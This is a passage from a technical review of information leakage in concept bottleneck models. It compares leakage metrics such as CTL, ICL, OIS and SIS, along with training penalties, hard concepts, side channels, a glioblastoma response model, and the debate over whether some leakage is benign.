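| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
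| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL does best overall. It beats OIS on every dataset, and all eight of its correlations are statistically significant. The evidence for ICL is weaker, since three of its correlations are not significant at the usual 5% level and OIS matches or slightly beats it on three of the artificial datasets. Parisini and colleagues infer that training mostly favours storing information about the answer, and that leakage between concepts is usually a secondary effect.

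For hospital use, the most relevant correlation is the 0.49 on skin lesions, the only medical dataset. It means that CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the correction score, compared with about half on the birds. The models also differed mainly in λ, and a low λ both increases leakage and makes correction go badly. The correlations therefore show that CTL can distinguish a badly trained model from a well trained one, but they are weaker evidence that it can rank two models with the same settings. Even a perfect measure of leakage would not correlate perfectly with the correction score, because that score misses some leakage.

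Parisini and colleagues published the paper in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026, and it has already influenced how others evaluate CBMs. *CBM-Bench* (2026), for example, adopts CTL as its leakage measure. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses ICL but calculates it differently. It first subtracts the two amounts of mutual information, then divides the difference by the entropies of the learned scores. Suppose two true concepts have 1 bit of entropy each and share 0.5 bits, while their learned scores have 2 bits each and share 1 bit. The original formula gives an ICL of 0, and the newer one gives 0.25. Readers can't compare ICL values from different papers without checking that the papers use the same formula.

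### Why the Oracle Impurity Score gives false alarms

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed OIS in 2023. For every pair of concepts i and j, one trains a small neural network to predict the true value of concept j from the model's score for concept i, and records its AUC. One then does the same using the true value of concept i. With k concepts, this gives two k × k tables of AUCs, and

OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the tables)

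Parisini and colleagues tested OIS on hard CBMs whose encoders had never trained on the task. By their definition, such models have no leakage, and CTL and ICL were close to zero. OIS was clearly above zero on every dataset, and about as high as for the leaky models in the pairs above. It also varied a lot when they evaluated the same model repeatedly, because each evaluation trains new networks. The uncertainty was usually too large to tell which of two models leaked more. OIS also can't detect leakage about the answer, because no part of it involves the answer.

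A later experiment in *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) suggests where the false alarms come from. OIS squares the differences, so it rises when a score contains too little information as well as when it contains too much. The diagonal of the table, where i equals j, shows how well the model's score for a concept predicts that same concept. A model that is merely bad at recognising its concepts will have large differences there. The paper splits OIS into its parts for five versions of a model that judges lung nodules on CT scans using six concepts. Between 54% and 60% of the squared OIS came from the diagonal, so OIS mostly measured weak concept recognition in these versions.

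The same study measures leakage between concepts by averaging only the off-diagonal AUCs and subtracting the average the true concepts would give. Giving each concept its own group of internal features lowered this excess by 0.024, and it fell in all five splits of the data. OIS barely changed, from 0.347 to 0.349.

The companion Niche Impurity Score (NIS) is meant to detect information about a concept that is spread over several other scores. It measures how well one can predict a concept without its "niche", the scores most entangled with it. Parisini and colleagues found that NIS was high for hard CBMs and tended to be lower for models that leaked more, although a leakage score should be higher for those models. Both older scores are still in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). A better OIS in such a paper may only mean that the model recognises its concepts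 more accurately.

### Testing the causes of leakage

With CTL and ICL, Parisini and colleagues could test the suspected causes of leakage one at a time. To study incomplete concept sets, they removed concepts from all five datasets and first checked how much this limited a head trained on the true values:

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Accuracy from all true concepts | Accuracy from the remaining ones |
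|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 1 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| dSprites | 2 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 |
| 3dshapes | 2 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| CUB | 90 of 112 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| HAM10K | 8 of 18 | 0.999 | 0.840 |

They then trained soft CBMs on each dataset with a low, medium and high λ, for a total of 15 combinations. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of them. With a low λ, the models with missing concepts were about as accurate as those with the full set, because leaked information made up for the missing concepts. Someone comparing only task accuracy would have concluded that the removed concepts didn't matter. With a high λ, accuracy fell.

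To test heads that are too simple, they gave soft CBMs linear heads on the three artificial datasets and changed the tasks so that no linear rule could solve them. Given the true concepts, the best linear head then scored between 69% and 86%, down from 100%. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 combinations, and a high λ was generally not enough to prevent it. They couldn't run this test on the birds or the skin lesions, where a linear head already gets nearly everything right from the true concepts.

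Increasing λ reduced leakage, but only down to a floor that depended on the type of model. The floor was higher for logit models than for soft ones, as expected if extra room in the representation allows more leakage. Beyond a λ of about 10, training often went wrong. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in soft models rose again to well above its minimum. So a designer has to measure leakage at several values of λ to find the best range, rather than just choosing a huge one.

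### Concept embedding models

CTL and ICL don't work directly on the vectors of a CEM, because estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting an estimate for a one-bit concept from an estimate for a 16-number vector would mix up leakage with differences in bias. For CEMs, Parisini and colleagues therefore drop the subtraction. They measure how much information the vectors contain about the answer, the other concepts and their own concept, and compare CEMs only with each other.

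Task accuracy rose and fell with the amount of information the vectors held about the answer, and had no clear relationship with concept accuracy. This supports the suspicion that a CEM gets its answers mainly from extra information in the vectors.

Stronger concept supervision didn't help as it does in ordinary CBMs. Raising λ, or making more random corrections during training, made each vector more informative about its own concept and about the other concepts too. No setting made the vectors more informative about their own concepts and less informative about the others. CTL and ICL for the probabilities shown to the user fell, much as they do in a CBM. An auditor who measured only those probabilities would conclude that leakage was disappearing when it was moving into the vectors.

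The correction score is also unreliable for these models. Several CEMs with severe leakage had a correction score near zero, because the vector that a correction selects also contains leaked information.

### Measuring what the named concepts leave out

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the scores add about the answer once all the true concepts are known:

leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

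Here C is the full set of true concepts and Ĉ is the full set of scores. Leakage is estimated by training two classifiers. The first predicts the answer from the true concepts alone, and the second predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. If the second classifier has a lower average loss, the difference is the estimated leakage.

This definition can give zero leakage when CTL does not. In the OR example, the two true concepts already determine the answer, so the scores can't add anything and the leakage is 0 bits, while CTL for concept 1 is 0.62. If the designer had labelled only concept 1, the same encoder would leak 0.5 bits by this definition. The definition suits cases like the biopsy model, where the hidden information (whether the cancer has spread) belongs to no named concept. It doesn't detect information that moves from one named concept to another, although this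 is enough to make a single correction go wrong. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures surplus accuracy by subtracting the best accuracy possible with the true concepts from the model's accuracy. This measure has the same limitation and is also 0 in the OR example.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) instead gives a condition on the data. Leakage about the answer Y can occur when the concept set C is incomplete, meaning that the input X contains information about Y that C does not (I(Y; X | C) > 0). When this condition holds, a particular model may or may not leak.

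Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control how much information leaked into the scores. The estimates fell as leakage decreased in nearly all settings, but how much and how steadily they fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information, because the second classifier predicted worse than the first despite receiving more input. They also ran a preliminary test on jointly trained soft CBMs, with the expected results, and left real datasets to future work.

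### Training on shuffled concepts

Park uses a test that doesn't require estimating information. He shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a horse might get the concept labels of a bus, but keeps each image's correct answer. He then retrains the model. The concept labels no longer describe the images, so a model that can use only their meaning should do no better than chance.

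Park ran this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 1%. A hard CBM and Park's own model, which both pass on only zeros and ones, each got 1.0%. In a label-free CBM, a language model proposes the concept names and a second program, CLIP, scores how well each image matches each name, so nobody has to label the concepts by hand. This model got 65.3% with the meaning of all 892 concepts scrambled and 64.8% with its proper concepts, so the scrambling made no real difference.

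Its head receives 892 continuous numbers computed from the image. Together, these numbers can preserve most of the information in the image features, whatever the numbers are named. Mahinpei and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale with their random concepts.

Two features of the test limit what the 65.3% can show. Label-free CBMs normally discard concepts that they can't learn well enough, but Park had to turn this filter off because it would have removed every shuffled concept. The test also retrains the model, so it shows how much information a design can pass through concepts with meaningless names, not necessarily how much a particular trained model does pass.

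Correcting the concepts of properly trained models gives more direct evidence for the same conclusion. Park corrected 50 randomly chosen concepts on CIFAR-10, a similar set with 10 classes and 143 concepts. This raised the accuracy of the hard CBM from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered that of the label-free model from 86.7% to 77.8%. *Measuring What Matters* reports a larger drop for 25 bird species, based on one training run. Correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5% but raised that of a CBM trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%.

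Some of this damage may come from CLIP's labels, which can be wrong or can mean something other than what their names suggest. *Measuring What Matters* therefore includes a test in which the "correction" is the model's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. The model's yes-or-no answer stays the same, and only the rest of the representation changes. On the benchmark's pictures of fictional robots, with concepts that did not fully match the underlying rule, this correction lowered a CEM's accuracy by 18 percentage points on the robots that received it, and left an ordinary CBM's accuracy unchanged. The test is useful because it needs no true concept labels, but it can't separate leakage from the model's uncertainty about a concept, since rounding a 0.6 up to 1 removes both.

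### Missing labels and missing thresholds

CTL, ICL and the measure from Makonnen and colleagues all require true concept values for the test cases. These are expensive to obtain in medicine and usually don't exist for label-free models. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing label-free designs on datasets that have human labels, but this would measure leakage in the design rather than in the model a hospital uses.

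Even when labels exist, leakage scores are calculated as if the labels captured everything about the concept. Suppose a label records only whether a bone spur is present, while the model's score rises with the size of the spur. Larger spurs tend to accompany worse arthritis, so CTL will be positive. A radiologist might reasonably say that size is part of the finding and that nothing improper has leaked. Label errors have a similar effect, because a model score that tracks the real finding better than the label does will also seem to contain too much information. CTL can't distinguish these cases from one in which the model's score contains hidden information about metastasis.

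A low score can also come from a model that ignores its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, an energy-based CBM had by far the lowest leakage, with a CTL of 0.002 compared with 0.052 for the ordinary CBM. Before any correction, this model predicts the answer from the image through a side channel that bypasses the concepts, so it can answer without extra information in its concept scores. Retraining it without teaching it the concepts raised its accuracy before correction in all four runs. CTL and ICL are therefore informative only if the head has no other access to the input.

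There is no agreed safe level of leakage. The rule from Parisini and colleagues ranks two models, and the floor they found for λ varies by model type. A hospital that measured a CTL of 0.05 could conclude that its model probably leaks less than one with a CTL of 0.10 and a similar ICL score, but not that 0.05 is low enough for its clinicians to correct concepts without making diagnoses worse.

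## Can a design guarantee that nothing leaks?

If a model's design ruled out leakage, nobody would need to agree on a safe level of it. The best candidate is the hard CBM, which passes only zeros and ones to the task head. In the OR example, rounding turns both 0.1 and 0.4 into 0, so the head receives the same input for both scores.

### Hard concepts

Parisini and colleagues call a CBM hard if it rounds its concepts and its two parts train independently, so that the encoder trains without the answer and the head trains only on true concept values. They conclude that such a model has no leakage by definition, which fits the near-zero CTL and ICL of their hard models. The correction score is also zero, but this adds no evidence, because the score compares the model's head with a head trained on the true concepts, and in an independently trained model those are the same head.

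Other papers report that hard concepts leak too. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* describes leakage in both soft and hard concepts and cites Mahinpei and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues, but those two groups found a different problem in hard or independently trained models. The random concepts in the digit experiment predicted odd or even because their true values already contained that information. The independently trained bird model seemed to rely on the wrong parts of the bird. Both findings are reasons to distrust a concept's name, but neither shows a binary score that contains more information than the true concept.

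The papers also measure leakage in different places. Almudévar and colleagues examined the internal scores before rounding and found that they carry about as much extra information in models that round as in ordinary CBMs. This is compatible with the zeros from Parisini and colleagues, because the head never receives the unrounded scores, though a user who sees them on a screen could still misread them. Under some definitions, hard concepts cannot leak. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), for example, defines leakage as the information about the answer that soft concepts add to hard ones.

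The training method matters because rounding alone doesn't prevent leakage. Suppose a jointly trained encoder reports "concept 1 present" whenever the OR answer is 1. This binary score reveals the answer completely, so its CTL is 0.62, the same as for the leaky soft score. But it is wrong about concept 1 in a quarter of cases, and checking concept accuracy will show this. Hard concepts do offer a limited guarantee, because a binary concept that is always right is identical to the true value and can't contain anything else.

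The guarantee weakens as errors add up. A binary concept that is right 95% of the time can carry at most 0.29 bits of information beyond its true value. For the 112 bird concepts together, the limit is about 32 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. Independently trained models could in principle come near this limit, but nothing suggests that they do, since their training does not reward errors that reveal the answer.

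Leakage can also return through averaging. Park describes hard CBMs that treat each concept score as a probability and average the head's output over the possible yes-or-no values. Suppose the head gives the answer 1 a probability of 1 when concept 1 is present and 0.3 when it is absent:

| Score for concept 1 | Averaged probability of answer 1 | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 | 0 |
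| 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model is always right and never uses concept 2, although the head receives only zeros and ones. If a user correctly enters "absent" when only concept 2 is present, the probability drops to 0.3 and the answer becomes wrong, just as in the soft model. Parisini and colleagues warn that sampling concepts does not prevent leakage about the answer unless the model also applies a hard threshold or its parts are trained independently. Models that average don't necessarily leak in this way. Park's hard CBM apparently didn't, since it scored no better than chance on shuffled concepts.

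### The price of a real bottleneck

When the concepts are nearly sufficient for the task, hard concepts reduce accuracy only slightly. In Park's main comparison, the hard CBM was less accurate than the soft one by 0.3 percentage points on the bird dataset, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100.

Missing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. With 8 of the 18 skin-lesion concepts removed, the true values of the remaining 10 allow only 84% accuracy, and a hard model with a working bottleneck can't recover the rest by leaking. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend training several heads on the true concepts before building anything else. If even complex heads do badly and nobody can supply more concepts, they conclude that the dataset does not suit a concept-based approach. This is a sensible check for a hospital to request because it needs no images and no finished model.

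### Autoregressive concepts and side channels

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed two ways to recover the lost accuracy. One is the autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts in a fixed order and uses each one to help predict the next. An ordinary hard CBM predicts each concept from the image independently of the others, so it may combine a black crown with a white throat even if the two rarely occur together. An autoregressive model can learn which combinations are plausible.

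The accuracy gains vary a lot between papers. On the birds, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports 76.1% for the autoregressive model and 64.4% for an independently trained hard CBM. Park's figures for the two are 69.2%, taken from an earlier paper, and 67.3%. The autoregressive model's fixed concept order also complicates corrections. If "crown colour" comes before "throat colour", correcting the throat doesn't directly update the crown, and the model has to approximate that update by sampling. Better knowledge of how concepts occur together may reduce interconcept leakage, according to Parisini and colleagues, but the model is still rewarded for storing the answer.

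The other proposal is a side channel, an unlabelled route from the image to the head. When the concept set is incomplete, missing information leaks into the named scores, and a separate route should prevent this. But Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that a spare slot often failed to capture a missing concept. Even if a side channel works well, the head may rely on it entirely, without using the concepts.

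Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how often the side channel changes a model's answer. They run each case twice, once normally and once with the side channel's content replaced by something that doesn't depend on the case, such as typical content from the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of cases in which both runs give the same answer. The method also works for CEMs if one treats the concept vectors as the side channel, which is useful because CTL and ICL don't work on those vectors.

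Suppose the designer of the OR model never labelled concept 2, and the side channel carries it. When concept 1 is present, the answer is 1 in both runs. When concept 1 is absent, the normal run gives the right answer, while the other run has to give the same answer every time, so the two runs agree half the time. SIS is therefore 75%.

Debot and Marra tested five designs on photographs of celebrities and on adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even for digit addition, where the concepts contain everything needed and some of the heads were flexible enough to use them. The researchers then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two runs. In one linear-head model that judged whether a celebrity was young, the penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed side-channel numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy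 hardly changed, at 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it.

Models with simple heads did worse on digit addition, where they were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. The side channel supplied combinations of concepts that a linear head cannot compute. The same limitation made the encoder distort its scores in the "exactly one of the two" example.

SIS has three limitations that matter in medicine:

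- It can look good when one answer is rare. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and the side channel alone decides who gets the diagnosis. Without it, the model calls everyone healthy, so the two runs still agree in 95% of cases.
- It needs a fairly large test set. By the formula Debot and Marra use, 1,000 cases give a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points. (Their own example gives 2 points, which is too narrow.)
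- It assumes that the concepts themselves don't leak, as they note. An ordinary CBM with severe leakage has no side channel, so its SIS is a perfect 100%.

The last limitation suggests that a model can satisfy the training penalty by moving information from the side channel into soft concept scores, where SIS doesn't detect it. Debot and Marra also criticise the completeness score from Havasi and colleagues, which estimates how much of the predictive information the concepts capture. That score can be high even when the model mostly uses its side channel. An auditor would need SIS to check the side channel and a leakage score to check the concepts.

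### Penalties on extra information

A different approach keeps continuous scores but penalises whatever the concept doesn't explain. In the minimal CBM from Almudévar and colleagues, each yes-or-no concept has a fixed target score, +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". During training the model adds random noise to its scores and minimises

task loss + β × concept loss + γ × (squared distance of each score from its target)

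In the OR example, 0.1 and 0.4 correspond to logits of about −2.2 and −0.4. Both mean "absent", so the new term pulls both towards −3 and closes the gap through which information leaked. The noise should help against very small gaps, because it has a standard deviation of 1 and the logits of 0.10 and 0.11 differ by only 0.1. The fixed targets also let a user know what number to enter when correcting a concept, which ordinary CBMs leave to convention.

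Almudévar and colleagues tested this on five sets of images. For each set, they left out some of the factors that the answer depends on and measured how much the scores revealed about those factors beyond what the true concepts reveal. Each table cell shows how much of the uncertainty about the missing factors the scores remove, followed by the accuracy of the answers, both in per cent.

| Images | Ordinary CBM | Autoregressive CBM | Minimal CBM, weak penalty | Minimal CBM, strong penalty |
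|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial) | 28.1 / 99.9 | 28.2 / 24.2 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (artificial) | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.9 / 75.5 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.6 / 89.9 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

On the artificial images, the strong penalty removed the extra information completely. Accuracy then fell to about the level of the autoregressive model, which suggests that the named concepts can't support much higher accuracy. The penalty also removed information about factors unrelated to the answer, and ordinary CBMs had kept some of this information.

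The results were much weaker on photographs, which are closer to medical images. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty lowered the extra information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult when images vary widely.

The Shapes3D row also shows a problem with the measurement. With the weak penalty, the scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the missing factors, yet the model was always right on a task where the concepts alone allow about 30% accuracy. Its scores must have contained a lot of information about the answer. The task is to name an object's shape, and the missing factors are the colours of the floor and walls. An encoder can store the shape without revealing the colours, so a test that measures only information about the colours will miss most of the leak.

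The designer also has to choose γ. Real data has no labels for the missing factors, so Almudévar and colleagues suggest using other measures as a guide, including OIS, which Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. The setting with the least leakage is not always the most useful, because when users corrected only some of the concepts, corrections worked best with a weak or medium penalty.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a broader penalty. Its training objective is to maximise

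I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C)

where X is the image, Z is an internal representation, C stands for the model's concepts and Y is the answer. The last term limits everything the concepts reveal about the image, including what they are supposed to reveal. In the OR example, a clean score for concept 1 carries 1 bit about the input and the leaky three-valued score carries 1.5 bits, so the penalty discourages that leak. But a score that simply copies the answer carries only 0.81 bits. The penalty would prefer it to the clean score, and the term I(C; Y) rewards it as well. Only the supervision of the concepts works against it. The penalty in the minimal CBM is better targeted, because it approximates the information a score adds once the true concept is known. That is 0 bits for the clean score and 0.5 bits for each of the leaky ones.

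Adding the paper's penalty to several existing designs usually improved accuracy. On aPY, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, a jointly trained soft CBM rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and the autoregressive model lost up to 0.8 points. Higher accuracy is weak evidence of less leakage, because closing a leak should normally reduce accuracy when concepts are incomplete, as it did for the minimal CBM. An independently trained hard CBM gained almost five points on the birds while getting slightly fewer concepts right, a result that is especially hard to attribute to cleaner concepts.

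### What a structural proof can show

Sometimes a design's equations are enough to show that it has no working bottleneck. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many label-free models compute their concept scores by multiplying image features by one matrix, then compute the answer by multiplying those scores by another. The two matrices can be multiplied into one, so with enough concepts the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the image features, whatever the concepts are called. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, such models exceeded 85% accuracy whether their concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

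Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the concept encoder so that the two matrices no longer combine into one. This removes the algebraic shortcut, but the concept scores are still continuous numbers that can hold extra information.

Proving that a design has no leak is harder, as a recent medical model shows. Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a CBM for patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It compares two MRI scans and assigns one of four categories from RANO 2.0, a set of clinical criteria for judging whether treatment is working: complete response, partial response, stable disease or progressive disease. The model works as follows:

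1. A neural network estimates the tumour's size on each scan, both as a volume and as a two-dimensional measure based on its diameters.
2. Fixed formulas calculate the percentage changes and compare them with clinical thresholds. For example, growth of at least 40% in volume counts as a sign of progression.
3. The model adds the time between the scans and a flag for new lesions, neither of which the network has to predict.
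4. A neural task head combines all this into one of the four categories.

The paper's "no-leakage" proposition is that if the head receives only these concepts and no direct image features, the prediction cannot depend on the image in any other way. This is true by the definition of a bottleneck, so it holds for any model with one. Whether this prevents leakage in practice depends on what counts as a concept. In TRACE, the head receives the whole vector from which the network calculates the estimated volume, not just the volume itself. Tarek and colleagues concede that this vector "may carry residual information beyond the scalar concept value".

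The displayed volume is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, plus a constant. With two entries, weights of 1 and a constant of 0, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 4. A clinician would see the same tumour volume for two patients with these vectors, but the head could make different predictions for them. TRACE can therefore leak information in the same way as a CEM.

Test results suggest that the head might use it. Tarek and colleagues tested TRACE on 361 pairs of scans from a dataset of 91 patients. They also applied the RANO thresholds directly to the true measurements, without a learned head. TRACE reached a macro F1 of 0.477 and the thresholds reached 0.346. Macro F1 averages performance over the four categories and is 1 for a perfect model. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the experts who labelled the scans also considered things the measurements don't capture, such as steroid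 treatment and clinical deterioration. If so, the concept set is incomplete, and the model can encode the missing information in the vectors.

This doesn't prove that TRACE leaks. The learned head may have found a better rule than the thresholds for the same measurements. Training a head on the true measurements alone, or retraining TRACE with the single numbers in place of the vectors, could separate the two explanations. The paper's ablations, which removed one component at a time, included neither test. They did show that removing the fixed formulas lowered macro F1 from 0.696 to 0.321 on the one data split used for this comparison.

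The structure does guarantee that when a clinician corrects a volume, the model recalculates every percentage and threshold flag that depends on it, so these quantities always agree with each other. In one misclassified case, correcting two volumes changed the prediction from complete response to the true category, progressive disease.

But consistent arithmetic doesn't make corrections safe. Suppose a tumour grew from 10 to 12 cm³, a 20% increase, which counts as stable. If the network estimates 5 and 6 cm³, both volumes are wrong but the change is still 20%. A clinician who corrects only the second volume gets 140% growth, from 5 to 12 cm³, which the formula classes as progression. This can happen without any leakage. When Tarek and colleagues corrected concepts in random order, performance fell below its starting point once they had corrected more than two concepts. Correcting the most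 useful concepts first worked much better, but they found that order by measuring each concept's benefit against the true answers, which a clinician wouldn't have.

So the proof covers the routes through the model and the arithmetic along them. It does not show how accurate the measurements are, what else the vectors contain, or whether partial corrections help. A fairly direct way to test the vectors for other information is to swap them between patients with the same displayed measurements and see whether the predicted category changes. If it does, the head is using something that the clinician cannot see.

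## Is leaked information always harmful?

Hidden information can be medically relevant. If TRACE's vectors contain signs of a patient's clinical decline, removing those signs would make the model easier to check but probably worse at judging whether treatment is working. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to eliminate all of it. He presented this argument in a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2026, and three months later co-wrote a reply identifying a serious gap in it.

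"Harm" can mean several things here. A leaky model may be inaccurate, its predictions may get worse when a user corrects a concept, or it may explain its answers incompletely. A model can have one of these problems but not another, so each needs its own evidence.

### The case for keeping some leakage

The argument starts from incomplete concept sets. For example, a model that can use only its concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles if those concepts don't include scales. Having a language model propose the concepts doesn't solve the problem. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that label-free CBMs still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their own designers' evaluations, which implies that their concepts leave something out. Label-free CBMs also need concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model with knowledge of the field, and specialised tasks may have neither.

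A designer with an incomplete concept set therefore has to accept lower accuracy or let other information reach the task head. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that losing accuracy is highly undesirable even when the model becomes more interpretable, and he cites user studies in which people preferred accuracy. This is reasonable for many uses, but a hospital might prefer a less accurate model if doctors could catch more of the model's mistakes.

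He then answers the usual objections to leakage, that it ruins concept correction and makes models less interpretable. Several leaky designs, including CEMs, respond to corrections at least about as well as models with very little leakage. As for interpretability, critics rarely define it in a measurable way, and he argues that nobody can test their claim until they do.

He does accept one worry, that the hidden information may be a shortcut. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for an irrelevant reason, such as a mark left by the scanner of a hospital that treats sicker patients. He sets this aside because all neural networks can learn shortcuts. That is true, but people recommend concept models partly because they should let a doctor notice when a diagnosis rests on the wrong thing, and a shortcut in a hidden route is much harder to notice.

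### What would make leakage benign

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage divides the representation of each concept into two parts. A user who corrects concept i changes the part C̄ᵢ and leaves the remainder Rᵢ alone. The simplest example is a hybrid CBM, which adds unlabelled numbers to the concept scores as a side channel. There, C̄ᵢ is the concept score and the unlabelled numbers are the remainder. Leakage is benign if two conditions approximately hold:

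Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

X is the input, Y the answer, C the true concepts, Ĉ the model's representations of them and R all the remainders together. The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Sufficiency means that the concepts and remainders together contain all the input's information about the answer. Localisation means that whatever a concept contributes to the answer is in the part the user can change.

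If the designer in the OR example never labelled concept 2, knowing the true value of concept 1 leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and the image could remove all of it. A side channel that carries concept 2 provides exactly those 0.5 bits, so it is sufficient.

The localisation formula works less well here. A clean score for concept 1 provides 0.5 bits about the answer once the content of the side channel is known, while the true value of concept 1 provides only 0.31 bits on its own. The formula therefore gives a mismatch of 0.19 bits, although this model keeps the two concepts perfectly separate. Localisation is a sensible idea, but the formula can penalise a clean design whenever a named concept and a missing one interact.

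To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-correction loss to training:

total loss = usual loss + λ_int × (task loss with every named concept set to its true value)

Each training step replaces the model's concept predictions with the true values, leaves the remainders as the encoder computed them, and penalizes the model if the resulting answer is wrong. Adding this procedure to a concept embedding model (CEM) made training take about 10% longer.

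He proves that minimising this term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. With the best possible head, the loss after full correction is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once the true concepts are known, so it can reduce the loss only by putting more of the missing information into R. In the OR example, a side channel that carries concept 2 reduces the loss from 0.5 bits to 0. The proof assumes that the head is flexible enough to learn the best rule. It also assumes, rather than proves, that corrections are localised, meaning that a fully corrected representation consists of the true concepts plus the remainders.

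For localisation, he instead hypothesises that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that the simplest way to use a corrected concept is to read it from where the user enters it. He tested this on an otherwise ordinary network with no concept loss. He picked one neuron per concept and overwrote these neurons with the true concept values when computing the full-correction loss. After training, entering true values improved the network's answers. The neurons also predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although nothing else in training had linked them to those concepts.

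Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that benign leakage is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and correctable. Benign leakage is a property of the representation, but the model's response to a correction also depends on the head. For example, a hybrid CBM can keep its concept scores separate from its unlabelled numbers and still have a head that gives the concepts little weight.

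### An experiment with 22 bird concepts

His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. Without the full-correction loss, several leaky designs hardly responded to corrections, including a jointly trained CBM with logits, a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled numbers, and a CEM trained without random corrections. With the loss, all three became more accurate as he corrected more concepts.

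He then compared the hybrid with an independently trained CBM, his baseline for a model without leakage:

| Measure | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with full-correction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in naming the species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Top-five concepts shared with an independent CBM | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The last row compares the heads, which are linear. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many two models shared. Two independent CBMs with different random starting points shared 4.45 of the five on average, and the hybrid shared 4.31 with an independent CBM, even though it had 522 inputs instead of 22. A hybrid trained without the full-correction loss shared only 2.01. He asks why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent model does.

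The gain in accuracy is large, but the independent CBM did badly mainly because it predicted concepts incorrectly, not because concepts were missing. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a 22-concept bird task in the same way and trained a linear classifier on the true concept values. It reached 84.9%, while a hard CBM, which had to predict the concepts from the photographs, reached 47.9%. The 22 concepts therefore contain enough information to beat the hybrid's 73.3%. A side channel can help by compensating for errors in predicting the concepts.

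A second task from Marcou and colleagues fits the argument about incompleteness better. They kept only 9 of 85 concepts for recognising 50 kinds of animal. A linear classifier given the true values of those nine reached 76.2% accuracy, and a hard CBM reached 68.2%. A CEM reached 91.9%, more than its linear head could have achieved from the named concepts alone. So leakage can supply missing information, as Espinosa Zarlenga says, but it can also hide that a model recognises its concepts poorly.

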